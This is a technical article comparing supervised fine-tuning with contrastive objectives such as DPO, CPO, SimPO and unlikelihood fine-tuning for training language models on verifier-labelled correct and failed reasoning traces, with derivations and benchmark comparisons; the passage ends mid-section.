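# Learning from unpaired correct and incorrect reasoning traces: contrastive objectives compared with supervised fine-tuning

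## Reasoning traces, verifier labels and supervised fine-tuning

A large language model can get better at mathematical and logical problems by training on earlier attempts at them, its own or another model's. Each attempt is a reasoning trace, which consists of written steps ending in an answer. Where a program can check the answers, it can label each trace correct or failed without a human reading it. The simplest way to use these traces is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the correct ones and discards the rest. The discarded traces can be most of the data. In *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ni, Nie and colleagues (2025) had between 5 and 400 failed traces for every correct one. Contrastive objectives use both kinds, raising the probability of correct traces and lowering that of failed ones, but the benefit is uncertain.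 In the experiments of Ni and colleagues, one way of using the failed traces beat SFT by a point or two on average, and another often did worse.

### How a model assigns a probability to a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and everything written so far. The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Papers on fine-tuning, *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) among them, call the model a policy, π, and write for a problem x and a trace y of T tokens:

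π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The product of a trace's token probabilities shrinks quickly with length, so a trace of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Training losses therefore use the logarithm of the product, which is a sum with one term per token (here 1,000 × ln 0.9, or about −105). Longer traces tend to have lower log-probabilities whatever their quality, and two traces that start with the same words share the terms for those words.

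Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of trace y fastest. Nearly every method for learning from traces can be described by which of these gradients it adds, which it subtracts, and how it weights them.

### What a verifier's label means

A verifier for mathematics usually checks the final answer but not the steps. It extracts the answer, often from a box requested in the prompt, and compares it with a stored solution under hand-written rules of equivalence. It assigns a reward r of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Across all problems, the traces with r = 1 form the correct set and the rest form the failed set.

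Both the correct and incorrect sets contain mislabelled traces. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on the output of a strong open reasoning model, using as the standard GPT-4o's judgements, which agreed closely with those of human annotators. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. For example, a rule-based verifier can reject "180 minutes" because the stored answer is "3 hours".

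When a verifier wrongly rejects a correct trace, SFT loses one training example, but a contrastive loss trains the model to make that trace less likely. This matters more as the model improves, because wrongly rejected traces make up a larger share of the failed set. Suppose a verifier with 86% recall labels 1,000 traces and accepts no wrong answers. If 200 traces have right answers, the verifier rejects 28 of them, which is about 3% of the 828 traces in the failed set. If 800 have right answers, it rejects 112, which is more than a third of the 312 in the failed set.

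The correct set has the opposite problem, since bad reasoning can end in a right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases by type. A trace may compute x = −5 instead of 5 and still pass, because the question asks for |x|. In a "miracle step", the trace jumps from invalid or disconnected working to the correct expression without deriving it. For *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Wang, Singh and colleagues drew 64 traces from an open model for each of 30 competition problems and had a panel of language models look for defects. The panel flagged 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers and 505 of the 1,536 with right answers, or about a third. That third is a rough estimate, because Wang and colleagues did not validate the panel's findings on these traces, and fatal defects were far rarer in traces with right answers (0.17 per trace, against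 2.31 in those with wrong answers).

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling produces the correct set by sampling many traces for each problem, running the verifier, and keeping the traces that pass. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) repeats this process in a loop. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote a rationale and an answer for each training question. Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the rationales that led to the right answer, used the new model to write the next batch, and repeated these steps until accuracy stopped rising. A problem that the model never solves contributes no training signal to this loop, so they showed the model the answer as a hint, collected the rationale it then wrote, and removed the hint from the training example. With these hints, the method reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, close to the 73.0%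 of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named the method rejection sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 traces per question from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and kept one correct trace for each distinct list of equations. LLaMA-7B reached 35.9% accuracy when fine-tuned on the dataset's own solutions alone, and 41.7% when the sampled traces were added. The 100 samples included about 53 correct traces per question but only about 5 distinct ones, and the gains depended on this variety. Pooling traces from several models raised the 7B model's accuracy to 49.3%, while a 33B model did not improve when trained on its own correct traces, which were less varied.

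In a running example, a model attempts four problems, A to D, eight times each, and gets 8, 3, 0 and 1 right. Rejection sampling keeps the 12 correct traces and discards the 20 failed ones. Eight of the 12 come from problem A, which the model can already solve, and none come from problem C.

### The SFT loss as a policy gradient

SFT minimises the average negative log-probability of the correct traces:

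L_SFT(θ) = −E[log π(y|x)], with (x, y) from the correct set

This looks like plain imitation, but it is closely related to reinforcement learning, where the goal is to maximise the expected reward J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] over traces that the model itself samples. To differentiate J, write it as a sum over all possible traces and use the identity ∇π = π ∇log π:

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)]

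In the policy gradient, a reward of 1 for correct traces and 0 for failed ones removes every failed trace from the average. This leaves the sum of ∇log π over correct traces, the same sum that a step of SFT on those traces follows. Zelikman and colleagues observed that when their own filter discards a failed rationale, this is the same operation as giving it a reward of zero.

The equality holds up to a scale factor. In the four-problem batch, the policy gradient divides the sum by all 32 traces and SFT divides it by 12, so the two steps have the same direction but different lengths, which the learning rate can correct for. Averaging within each problem first gives A, B and D equal weight and changes the objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with enough samples, dividing by the number of correct traces per problem follows the gradient of log p, where p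 is the success rate, instead of the gradient of p. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, hard problems get more weight than they do under the policy gradient. Capping the number of traces per problem moves training towards this second objective.

The average of ∇log π over a model's own samples is exactly zero in expectation, because probabilities sum to one. So if the model really does solve problem A every time, A's eight traces add only noise to the first step. For the same reason, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. Rewards of +1 and −1, which push down the probability of failed traces, therefore give the same expected direction as rewards of 1 and 0. Failed traces add no new direction when the traces are on-policy (sampled from the current model) and samples are unlimited, though they can make the estimate less noisy when there are only a few samples per problem.

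All of this needs on-policy data. Ni and colleagues warn that the resemblance between the SFT gradient and the policy gradient may break down once the weights shift during fine-tuning, or when the traces come from a search algorithm. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that the SFT gradient averages over a fixed corpus, while the policy gradient averages over outputs of the current model.

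When the traces are off-policy, drawn from a distribution μ rather than from the current model π, SFT on filtered data still maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, as Qin and Springenberg (2025) argue in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. The model's expected reward equals E[(π/μ) r] over traces from μ. Because u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u, this is at least E[r log π], which SFT on filtered data maximises, plus terms that do not depend on θ. The bound is tight when π equals μ and loosens as π moves away from μ. Qin and Springenberg reweight the traces to tighten it, and report that the resulting model scores 66.7% on the AIME 2024 competition problems.

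SFT raises only the log-probabilities of correct traces, which cannot exceed zero, so its objective has an upper bound. Contrastive losses also lower the log-probabilities of failed traces, which can fall without limit, so these losses must either do without such a bound or replace it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes the stability of SFT-type methods to this bound and describes removing failed traces as a simple guard against catastrophic failure of the model.

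### Matched pairs, the reference model and DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the standard method that does use failures, for learning from human preferences between two replies to the same prompt. In reasoning work, the verifier replaces the human, and the data consist of matched pairs of one correct trace y⁺ and one failed trace y⁻ for the same problem.

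The derivation starts from a reinforcement learning objective with a leash: maximise expected reward, minus β times the divergence of the model from a reference model, π_ref. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually taken after a first round of SFT. The best policy under this objective has a known form, π_ref multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

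r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible trace, far too expensive to compute. DPO avoids it with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ is σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ is the logistic function. Both traces answer the same problem, so log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. What is left is the DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])]

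The cancellation is also the reason DPO needs matched pairs. With traces from two different problems, two different constants would remain.

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of y⁺ by 5 and lowers that of y⁻ by 5, the argument of σ becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Each step raises y⁺ and lowers y⁻, with both changes scaled by the same weight. This weight drops from 0.5 to 0.27 in this example, so pairs that the model already separates well count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

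DPO can score lower than SFT even though it also trains on incorrect traces. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in repeated rounds on its own samples. Rejection sampling with SFT averaged 52.3% over three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.8% for DPO and 56.3% for GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each trace against the others for the same problem. The DPO runs used a different codebase, so the 3.5-point gap between SFT and DPO cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

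Pairing also restricts a method to problems that have both correct and failed traces. In the four-problem batch, only B and D have both. They yield 15 and 7 possible pairs, but these 22 pairs include only 4 of the 12 correct traces and 12 of the 20 failed ones, and all seven of D's pairs use the same correct trace. Real data are similarly lopsided. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, sampled an open 7B model on a large set of mathematics problems. The model almost always solved about 40% of them and almost never solved about 18%.

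A paired method may lose less than the counts suggest, because the traces DPO cannot use may be the least valuable ones in the batch, at least when the model itself wrote them. By the algebra above, problem A's correct traces carry little signal when they are on-policy. For problem C, Xiong and colleagues found that on-policy training on problems where every sample fails can significantly hurt the model.

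### Two senses of "unpaired"

The literature uses "unpaired" to describe both data and losses. In unpaired data, each trace has a label, but there may be no trace with the opposite label for the same problem. An unpaired loss is a sum with one term per trace, and each term can be computed without reference to any other trace. The SFT loss has this form, but the DPO loss does not, because its logistic function takes the difference between two traces' scores as input.

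A loss that splits into separate terms for good and bad examples can also run on paired data, and researchers often test it that way. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the "unpaired" experiments use a paired dataset with each pair split into two single examples. Such a test shows that the loss works without information about which examples are paired, but not whether it would work if one example in each pair were missing. *KTO* (2024) raises this concern about its own results, which came from n pairs used as 2n examples, and reports two further tests. Training still beat DPO when up to 90% of the desirable outputs were removed, which left most undesirable outputs without a match. It also beat DPO with only one output per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Both tests used general preference data rather than reasoning traces with verifier labels.

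Whether a method needs pairs is independent of whether it needs a reference model, which takes extra memory and computation. CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) and SimPO are contrastive losses that use matched pairs but no reference model, as the formulas collected by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) in *SimPO* show. KTO evaluates each trace relative to a reference model, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also lists as a requirement for DPO. Unlikelihood fine-tuning, which Ni and colleagues apply to unpaired traces, needs neither pairs nor a reference model.

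| Method | Needs matched pairs? | Needs a reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct traces | No | No |
| DPO | Yes | Yes |
| CPO | Yes | No |
| SimPO | Yes | No |
| KTO | No | Yes |
| Unlikelihood fine-tuning | No | No |

### Metrics and benchmarks

Most comparisons report pass@1, the chance that one sampled trace is correct, which researchers estimate by averaging over several samples per problem. For the four-problem batch, it is 12/32, or 37.5%. Some papers instead report the accuracy of a single greedy trace, in which the model always picks the most likely token. This can differ from pass@1 by a few points for the same model. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For a problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the model's true success rate on problem D is one in eight, its pass@8 on D is about 66%. A method can raise pass@1 by making the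 model more consistent on problems like B without improving pass@k on problems like C.

Five benchmarks recur in this literature:

- Countdown: combine a handful of given numbers with basic arithmetic to hit a target number.
- Game of 24: the same game with four numbers and a fixed target of 24.
- GSM8K: grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.
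- MATH-500: 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers.

GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 differ widely in difficulty. One 7B model that Huang and colleagues trained scored 92.8% on GSM8K, 80.0% on MATH-500 and 15.3% on AIME 2024. The benchmarks also differ widely in precision. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If those problems are treated as a random sample of similar ones, a score near 15% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, compared with 1.8 for a score of 80% on MATH-500. Sampling many answers to each problem does not remove the error that comes from the choice of problems. Xiong and colleagues left AIME 2024 out of their comparison because the trend on it was very noisy for every algorithm they tried.

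## CPO and SimPO: contrastive losses built on matched pairs

CPO and SimPO both need matched pairs, but a verifier labels traces one at a time, so training with either loss requires pairing the labelled traces first.

### Turning labelled traces into pairs

For their puzzle experiments, Ni and colleagues kept only problems that had at least one correct and one failed trace. They then paired each correct trace with each of E failed traces drawn at random from the same problem, where E was the number of training epochs (2 for Countdown and 10 for Game of 24). With E = 2, the four-problem batch would yield six pairs from problem B and two from D.

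This procedure dropped no correct traces on Game of 24 and between 0.1% and 5.8% of them on Countdown. It can drop far more of the failed traces, because a failed trace cannot be paired if its problem has no correct trace. The 7B model's own samples left 62.4% of the Countdown training problems unsolved, and the 1.5B model's left 80% unsolved.

Ni and colleagues suggest that discarding these traces helps explain why CPO-SimPO, a joint loss defined below, scored below SFT on Countdown. Their results give this explanation little support. With the 7B model, CPO-SimPO trailed SFT by just under 5 points whether pairing removed 2.5% of the correct traces or 0.1%, and whether 62% of the problems had no correct trace or 13%.

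Sampling more traces per problem brings more problems into the paired data, since a hard problem may need many attempts before one succeeds. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) gives results for a 7B model trained with a multi-turn form of DPO. Going from 6 traces per problem to 12 raised accuracy from 82.0% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 49.2% to 51.2% on MATH. Going from 12 to 30, which takes two and a half times as many samples, added 0.4 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH.

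### From DPO to CPO

DPO scores a trace by how far its log-probability has moved from the reference model's. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, objected to the cost of running that second model. They replaced it with a uniform distribution, which gives every output the same probability. The two reference terms in the DPO loss are then equal and cancel, which leaves

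L_pref(θ) = −E[log σ(β log π(y⁺|x) − β log π(y⁻|x))]

Xu and colleagues justify the replacement with a theorem. If the reference model is an ideal policy, π_w, that always produces the preferred output, then L_pref is an upper bound on the DPO loss plus a constant. The proof sets π_w(y⁺|x) to 1, which leaves y⁻ with probability 0 and makes both the DPO loss and the constant infinite. Most mathematics problems also have many correct traces, which cannot all have probability 1. The theorem is therefore better read as a motivation for L_pref than as a guarantee.

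The second part of CPO is a constraint that keeps the model close to π_w, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. When π_w(y⁺|x) is 1, this divergence reduces to −log π(y⁺|x), which is the SFT loss on the preferred output. Adding it with a weight λ gives

L_CPO(θ) = L_pref(θ) − λ E[log π(y⁺|x)]

Xu and colleagues tested the loss on machine translation, with λ = 1 and β = 0.1. Their starting model averaged 82.7 on an automatic quality score for translations out of English. SFT on the preferred translations brought the average to 82.4, DPO to 82.1 and CPO to 85.7. Removing either term of the CPO loss lowered the scores, and adding the SFT term to DPO improved DPO significantly. So at least part of CPO's advantage over DPO came from the SFT term, not from dropping the reference model.

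Two other methods share the initials CPO. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the DPO loss, including its reference model, to pairs of single reasoning steps that follow the same earlier steps. *Beyond Entropy* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Contrastive Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't use preference pairs. It adjusts the reward signal for each token according to how much the token's probability changes when the model is shown a reference answer.

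### SimPO: average log-probabilities and a margin

L_pref compares sums over tokens, so the length of a trace affects the comparison. Suppose a correct trace has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3, and a failed one has 60 tokens with an average of −0.4. The sums are −30 and −24. By that measure the failed trace is the more likely of the two, although the model is more confident in the typical token of the correct one. SimPO divides each sum by the number of tokens in the trace, |y|, and subtracts a margin γ:

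L_SimPO(θ) = −E[log σ((β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ)]

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the correct trace scores −0.6 and the failed one −0.8. The 0.2 difference is 0.8 short of the margin, so the loss is 1.17. The correct trace reaches the margin when its average log-probability per token is γ/β = 0.5 higher than the failed trace's, which makes its typical token about 1.6 times as probable.

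Both changes raised the win rate in the chat experiments of Meng and colleagues. One SimPO model won 21.5% of comparisons on a chat benchmark that corrects for length. Without the division by length, the win rate fell to 11.9% and the model produced long, repetitive text. With γ = 0, the win rate was 16.8%. Raising γ increased the win rate at first and then reduced it, and also lowered the log-probability of the preferred replies.

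Good settings of β lay between 2.0 and 2.5 and those of γ between 0.3 and 1.6, so γ/β was never above 0.8. Ni and colleagues instead used their software library's defaults, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, for which γ/β is 5. That margin requires the typical token of the correct trace to be about 150 times as probable as that of the failed one. Few pairs can reach it, so the loss keeps pushing apart pairs that the model already separates well. SimPO's near-zero scores on Countdown come from this setting, so they are weak evidence about how SimPO performs as Meng and colleagues tuned it.

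CPO-SimPO, which Haoran Xu released as code in 2024, combines SimPO's comparison with CPO's SFT term:

L_CPO-SimPO(θ) = L_SimPO(θ) − λ E[log π(y⁺|x)]

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO's reference model doubles memory use and processing time. Meng and colleagues measured a smaller saving from dropping it. SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation.

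### What sets the size of each update

For one pair, a training step on the CPO loss moves the parameters in the direction

wβ [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)] + λ ∇log π(y⁺|x), with w = σ(β log π(y⁻|x) − β log π(y⁺|x))

The weight w is close to 1 when the failed trace is much more likely under the model, and close to 0 when the correct trace is much more likely. In DPO every pair starts at w = 0.5, but in CPO the starting weight depends on length. If every token has a log-probability of −0.3 and β is 0.1, a pair with a correct trace of 150 tokens and a failed trace of 50 starts at w = 0.95. If the lengths are swapped, w starts at 0.05, so the first pair gets about twenty times the weight of the second only because of the trace lengths.

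The SimPO direction is

w [(β/|y⁺|) ∇log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

where w is now σ of γ minus the difference between the two scores. Length no longer distorts w, but it does affect the push on each token, which is larger in the shorter trace. This matters when two traces open with the same steps. In L_pref the upward and downward pushes on the shared opening cancel exactly. In SimPO they cancel only if the traces have equal length, and if the correct trace is the longer one, the step makes the opening of both traces less likely.

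In CPO-SimPO, the SFT term can be much larger than the comparison term. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the values Ni and colleagues used, and a correct trace of 100 tokens, the SFT term multiplies ∇log π(y⁺|x) by 1 and the comparison term multiplies it by at most 0.001. Even if the software averages the SFT term over tokens, the ratio is at least ten to one. CPO-SimPO with these settings is therefore close to plain SFT on the paired correct traces, which makes it harder to explain why it scored 5 points below SFT on Countdown.

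### Why paired losses need an SFT term on reasoning tasks

L_pref depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so the model can lower it while both of them fall. Suppose the correct trace starts at a log-probability of −30 and the failed one at −32, and training moves them to −40 and −60. With β = 0.1, L_pref drops from 0.60 to 0.13 even though the correct trace has become about 22,000 times less likely. This can happen in practice because the two traces share many tokens, so updates that lower the failed trace's probability can also lower the correct one's. In the same example, the full CPO loss with λ = 1 rises from 30.6 to 40.1 because the SFT term penalizes the fall in the correct trace's log-probability. The SFT term also keeps its full weight throughout training, whereas w shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair.

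Meng and colleagues credit Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) with first observing the problem. It can hinder learning from mathematical pairs in which a single token flips the label, as when "2 + 2 = 4" becomes "2 + 2 = 5". Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds an SFT loss calibrated against the reference model. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added a plain SFT term to DPO and found it crucial. Ni and colleagues call a single round of this method RPO and write its loss as

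L_RPO(θ) = L_DPO(θ) − λ E[(1/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x)]

Over repeated rounds, Pang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K from 55.6% to 81.6%. That gain comes from the whole procedure, not the SFT term alone. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* cites work in which, with the SFT term, the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses rise. In that case, failed traces become more likely, and the comparison only keeps their log-probabilities from rising as fast as those of correct traces.

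DPO can improve accuracy on such pairs even without an SFT term. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) made failed steps by replacing the digits in correct GSM8K steps with random ones, much like the "2 + 2 = 5" case. They first fine-tuned an 11B model on the correct steps, which brought it to 55.4% on GSM8K. Training it further with DPO raised that to 58.9%. This is 3.5 points above SFT, though the DPO model also had more training.

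Meng and colleagues also tested their chat models on GSM8K. The table shows the accuracy of two Mistral 7B models after SFT and after further training with each loss. SLiC-HF, ORPO and RRHF are other paired losses with an SFT term.

| Loss | SFT term? | Mistral-Base (%) | Mistral-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | – | 28.1 | 40.5 |
| DPO | No | 21.8 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | No | 22.2 | 35.3 |
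| KTO | No | 38.5 | 38.8 |
| CPO | Yes | 33.1 | 38.7 |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 33.7 | 39.7 |
| ORPO | Yes | 42.2 | 36.9 |
| RRHF | Yes | 4.8 | 37.8 |

SimPO lost 5 to 6 points on both models. Meng and colleagues think ORPO held up because of its SFT term, and on Mistral-Base the CPO and SLiC-HF results fit that explanation. The RRHF and KTO results do not, since RRHF collapsed despite having an SFT term and KTO gained 10 points without one. On Mistral-Instruct, every loss, including ORPO, scored below the SFT model. The training data were general chat preferences, so the table shows how chat training affected arithmetic, not how SimPO or CPO would do on pairs of correct and failed reasoning traces.

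### CPO on reasoning traces: the multi-table study

*Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (Singh, Su and Howard, 2026) directly tests CPO on reasoning traces. The model must answer a question by finding the relevant rows in several database tables and linking them. GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step trace for each training question, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted the 58% of traces whose final answers matched the stored ones. Gemini then wrote an incorrect version of each accepted trace, with instructions to change numbers, logic or names so that the answer was wrong, while keeping the text plausible and the layout the same. Because Gemini could write an incorrect trace for any question, every correct trace had a partner.

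Singh and colleagues trained three open models on 1,920 such pairs and compared SFT on the answers alone, SFT on the correct traces, DPO, and CPO. The table gives average accuracy over four test sets.

| Training | Qwen3-14B (%) | Mistral-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 25.0 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| SFT on correct traces | 30.5 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| DPO | 16.8 | 26.3 | 21.8 |
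| CPO | 41.3 | 34.3 | 33.0 |

The paper's headline gains of 9.7 to 16.3 points are over SFT on answers. Over SFT on correct traces, the fairer baseline for judging what the failed traces add, CPO gained 10.8, 10.5 and 4.2 points. DPO used the same pairs as CPO and started from the same checkpoint, the model already fine-tuned on correct traces, but on Qwen and Llama it ended well below that starting point. This is consistent with a paired loss needing an SFT term on long reasoning traces, although CPO also differs from DPO in having no reference model.

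The size of CPO's gain is uncertain for two reasons. First, CPO trained the trace-SFT model for two more epochs, and no baseline used those epochs for more SFT. Second, accuracy rose unevenly with the amount of data. On MMQA, the test set closest to the training questions, Qwen trained with CPO scored 28.2% with half the pairs, 31.5% with three quarters and 50.0% with all of them. With three quarters of the pairs, CPO did no better than SFT on the full set of correct traces, which scored 32.0%. The last 480 pairs added 18.5 points, while the previous 480 added only 3.3, and variation between training runs may explain part of that jump.

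GPT-4o wrote all the correct traces and Gemini all the failed ones, so a model can lower the contrastive part of the loss by favouring GPT-4o's style over Gemini's, whether or not it gets better at spotting errors. Singh and colleagues found that pairs from two different writers worked better than pairs from one, which they attribute to the clearer contrast between correct and incorrect reasoning. The contrast in style may instead have made the models imitate GPT-4o more closely. If so, the higher accuracy would still be real, but it would not come from learning to avoid mistakes.

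The digit replacement that Lahlou and colleagues used removes this shortcut, since the two steps differ only in their digits. But models can learn less from artificial errors. When Xu and colleagues made rejected translations by deleting and swapping words in the preferred ones, CPO's score for translation out of English fell from 85.7 to 83.1, close to the starting model's 82.7. Sampling both traces from the same model and labelling them with a verifier gives natural errors in a single style, but only for problems the model solves some of the time.

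## Unlikelihood fine-tuning on unpaired traces

Unlikelihood fine-tuning (UFT) adds a penalty on failed traces to the ordinary SFT loss. It computes the penalty for each failed trace separately, so it needs no pairing step. In the four-problem batch, UFT can use all 20 failed traces, including the eight from problem C that a paired loss has to leave out. Ni and colleagues call the two parts of the loss learning and forgetting, and an earlier version of their paper was titled *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting* (2025).

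### The loss and where it came from

Let E₊ be the average over the correct set and E₋ the average over the failed set. The loss is

L_UFT(θ) = −E₊[log π(y|x)] − α E₋[log(1 − π(y|x))]

The first term is plain SFT. The second is zero when a failed trace has probability 0 and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. The constant α weights the second term.

The unlikelihood penalty comes from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), which used it to stop language models from producing degenerate, repetitive text. At each position, the loss added −log(1 − p) for every token on a list of unwanted candidates, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The paper also has a "sequence-level" version, so called because it trains on passages the model has generated, but it still applies the penalty to individual tokens.

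Ni and colleagues apply the penalty to the probability of the whole trace, which makes a moderate difference on short traces and a very large one on long traces.

### How hard the penalty pushes

Write p for π(y|x), the probability of a failed trace. The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and ∇p equals p ∇log p, so

∇[−log(1 − p)] = [p/(1 − p)] ∇log p

A training step moves against this gradient, so it lowers the log-probability of the failed trace with weight αp/(1 − p), while the SFT term raises the log-probability of each correct trace with weight 1.

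A cruder way to use failed traces is to minimise log π(y|x) on them, the reverse of SFT. This is usually called gradient ascent because it increases the SFT loss. It gives every failed trace a weight of 1, however probable the trace is.

| Probability of the failed trace | Unlikelihood loss | Unlikelihood weight, p/(1 − p) | Gradient ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
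| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

Gradient ascent gives an incorrect trace the same weight whether the model would write it once in a million attempts or nine times in ten. Since log p has no lower bound, training can keep reducing it indefinitely and changing parameters that the model needs for everything else. The unlikelihood penalty has a minimum of zero, and its gradient shrinks as the penalty approaches that minimum.

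At the top of the table, the weight p/(1 − p) goes to infinity as p approaches 1, but the gradient stays finite because ∇log p shrinks at the same time. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and turns the logits into probabilities. For a single token, the derivative of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p. The size of the gradient with respect to that logit is therefore p/(1 − p) × (1 − p) = p, which can't exceed 1.

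When p is small, −log(1 − p) is almost equal to p. The penalty is then close to the average probability of the failed traces, and each failure counts in proportion to how likely the current model is to write it. This is useful for off-policy data, because a search procedure may turn up many failures that the model would hardly ever produce, and UFT largely ignores them. If the failed set lists each distinct failure once, the penalty moves the model in nearly the same direction as a policy gradient step with a reward of −1 for each of those failures, because the factor p weights them as sampling does in the policy gradient.

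Lowering the probability of one trace must raise the total probability of the others, and the penalty alone doesn't favour correct ones. Suppose that at some step the model gives three continuations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first leads to a failure. The penalty pushes the first logit down by 0.6 and the other two up by 0.45 and 0.15, in the same 3:1 ratio as their probabilities. The second continuation therefore gains most, whether or not it is correct. The SFT term can steer the freed probability towards a correct trace on problem B but not on problem C, where UFT works by ruling out incorrect traces.

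Ruling out wrong answers is more informative when there are fewer ways to be wrong. In Game of 24, the first move combines two of four numbers, which gives at most 36 options, counting both orders for subtraction and division. The second move has at most 18 options and the third at most 6, for at most 3,888 complete sequences of moves. A dataset with hundreds of incorrect traces can rule out a fair part of that space. A page of algebra can go wrong in far more ways, so ruling out a few hundred of them teaches the model little. Results on these puzzles may therefore overstate how well UFT would work on open-ended mathematics.

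### Openings that both sets share

Correct and failed traces for the same problem often begin alike, by restating the question or making the same sensible first move. Suppose an opening makes up an equal share of both sets, and let q be its probability. If the penalty applies to the opening itself, the terms that involve it are −log q − α log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives

1/q = α/(1 − q), so q = 1/(1 + α)

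For small α this is close to 1 − α, the value that Ni and colleagues give. It is exactly 1 − α if the SFT term has weight 1 − α instead of 1. The reason for keeping α small is that the model would write a good opening only half the time with α = 1, compared with 99% of the time with α = 0.01.

Penalizing every token makes the constraint tighter, because the reductions in probability compound. If 20 shared tokens each settle at 1/(1 + α), the whole opening has a probability of 0.15 when α is 0.1, 0.82 when α is 0.01 and 0.98 when α is 0.001. If the opening is c times as common among failed traces as among correct ones, q becomes 1/(1 + αc). With α = 0.01, an opening that makes up 10% of the correct set and 50% of the failed set (c = 5) settles near 0.95.

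The effect is weaker when the penalty applies to whole traces, as in the loss above. If a correct trace and a failed trace share an opening, the SFT term pushes the opening's probability up with weight 1 and the penalty pushes it down with weight αp/(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the entire failed trace. The upward push is stronger whenever p is below 1/(1 + α), which is nearly always. The model can also satisfy both terms by keeping the opening at probability 1 and making the failed continuation unlikely, after which the penalty no longer pushes the opening down. The 1 − α result is therefore best read as a worst case for UFT and as a real constraint on versions that penalise tokens one by one. Traces share more than their openings, and gradient entanglement, which is interference through the model's parameters, is a wider problem.

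### Long traces almost escape the penalty

A drawback of the factor p/(1 − p) is that the penalty shrinks along with the probability of the whole trace, which falls exponentially with the trace's length.

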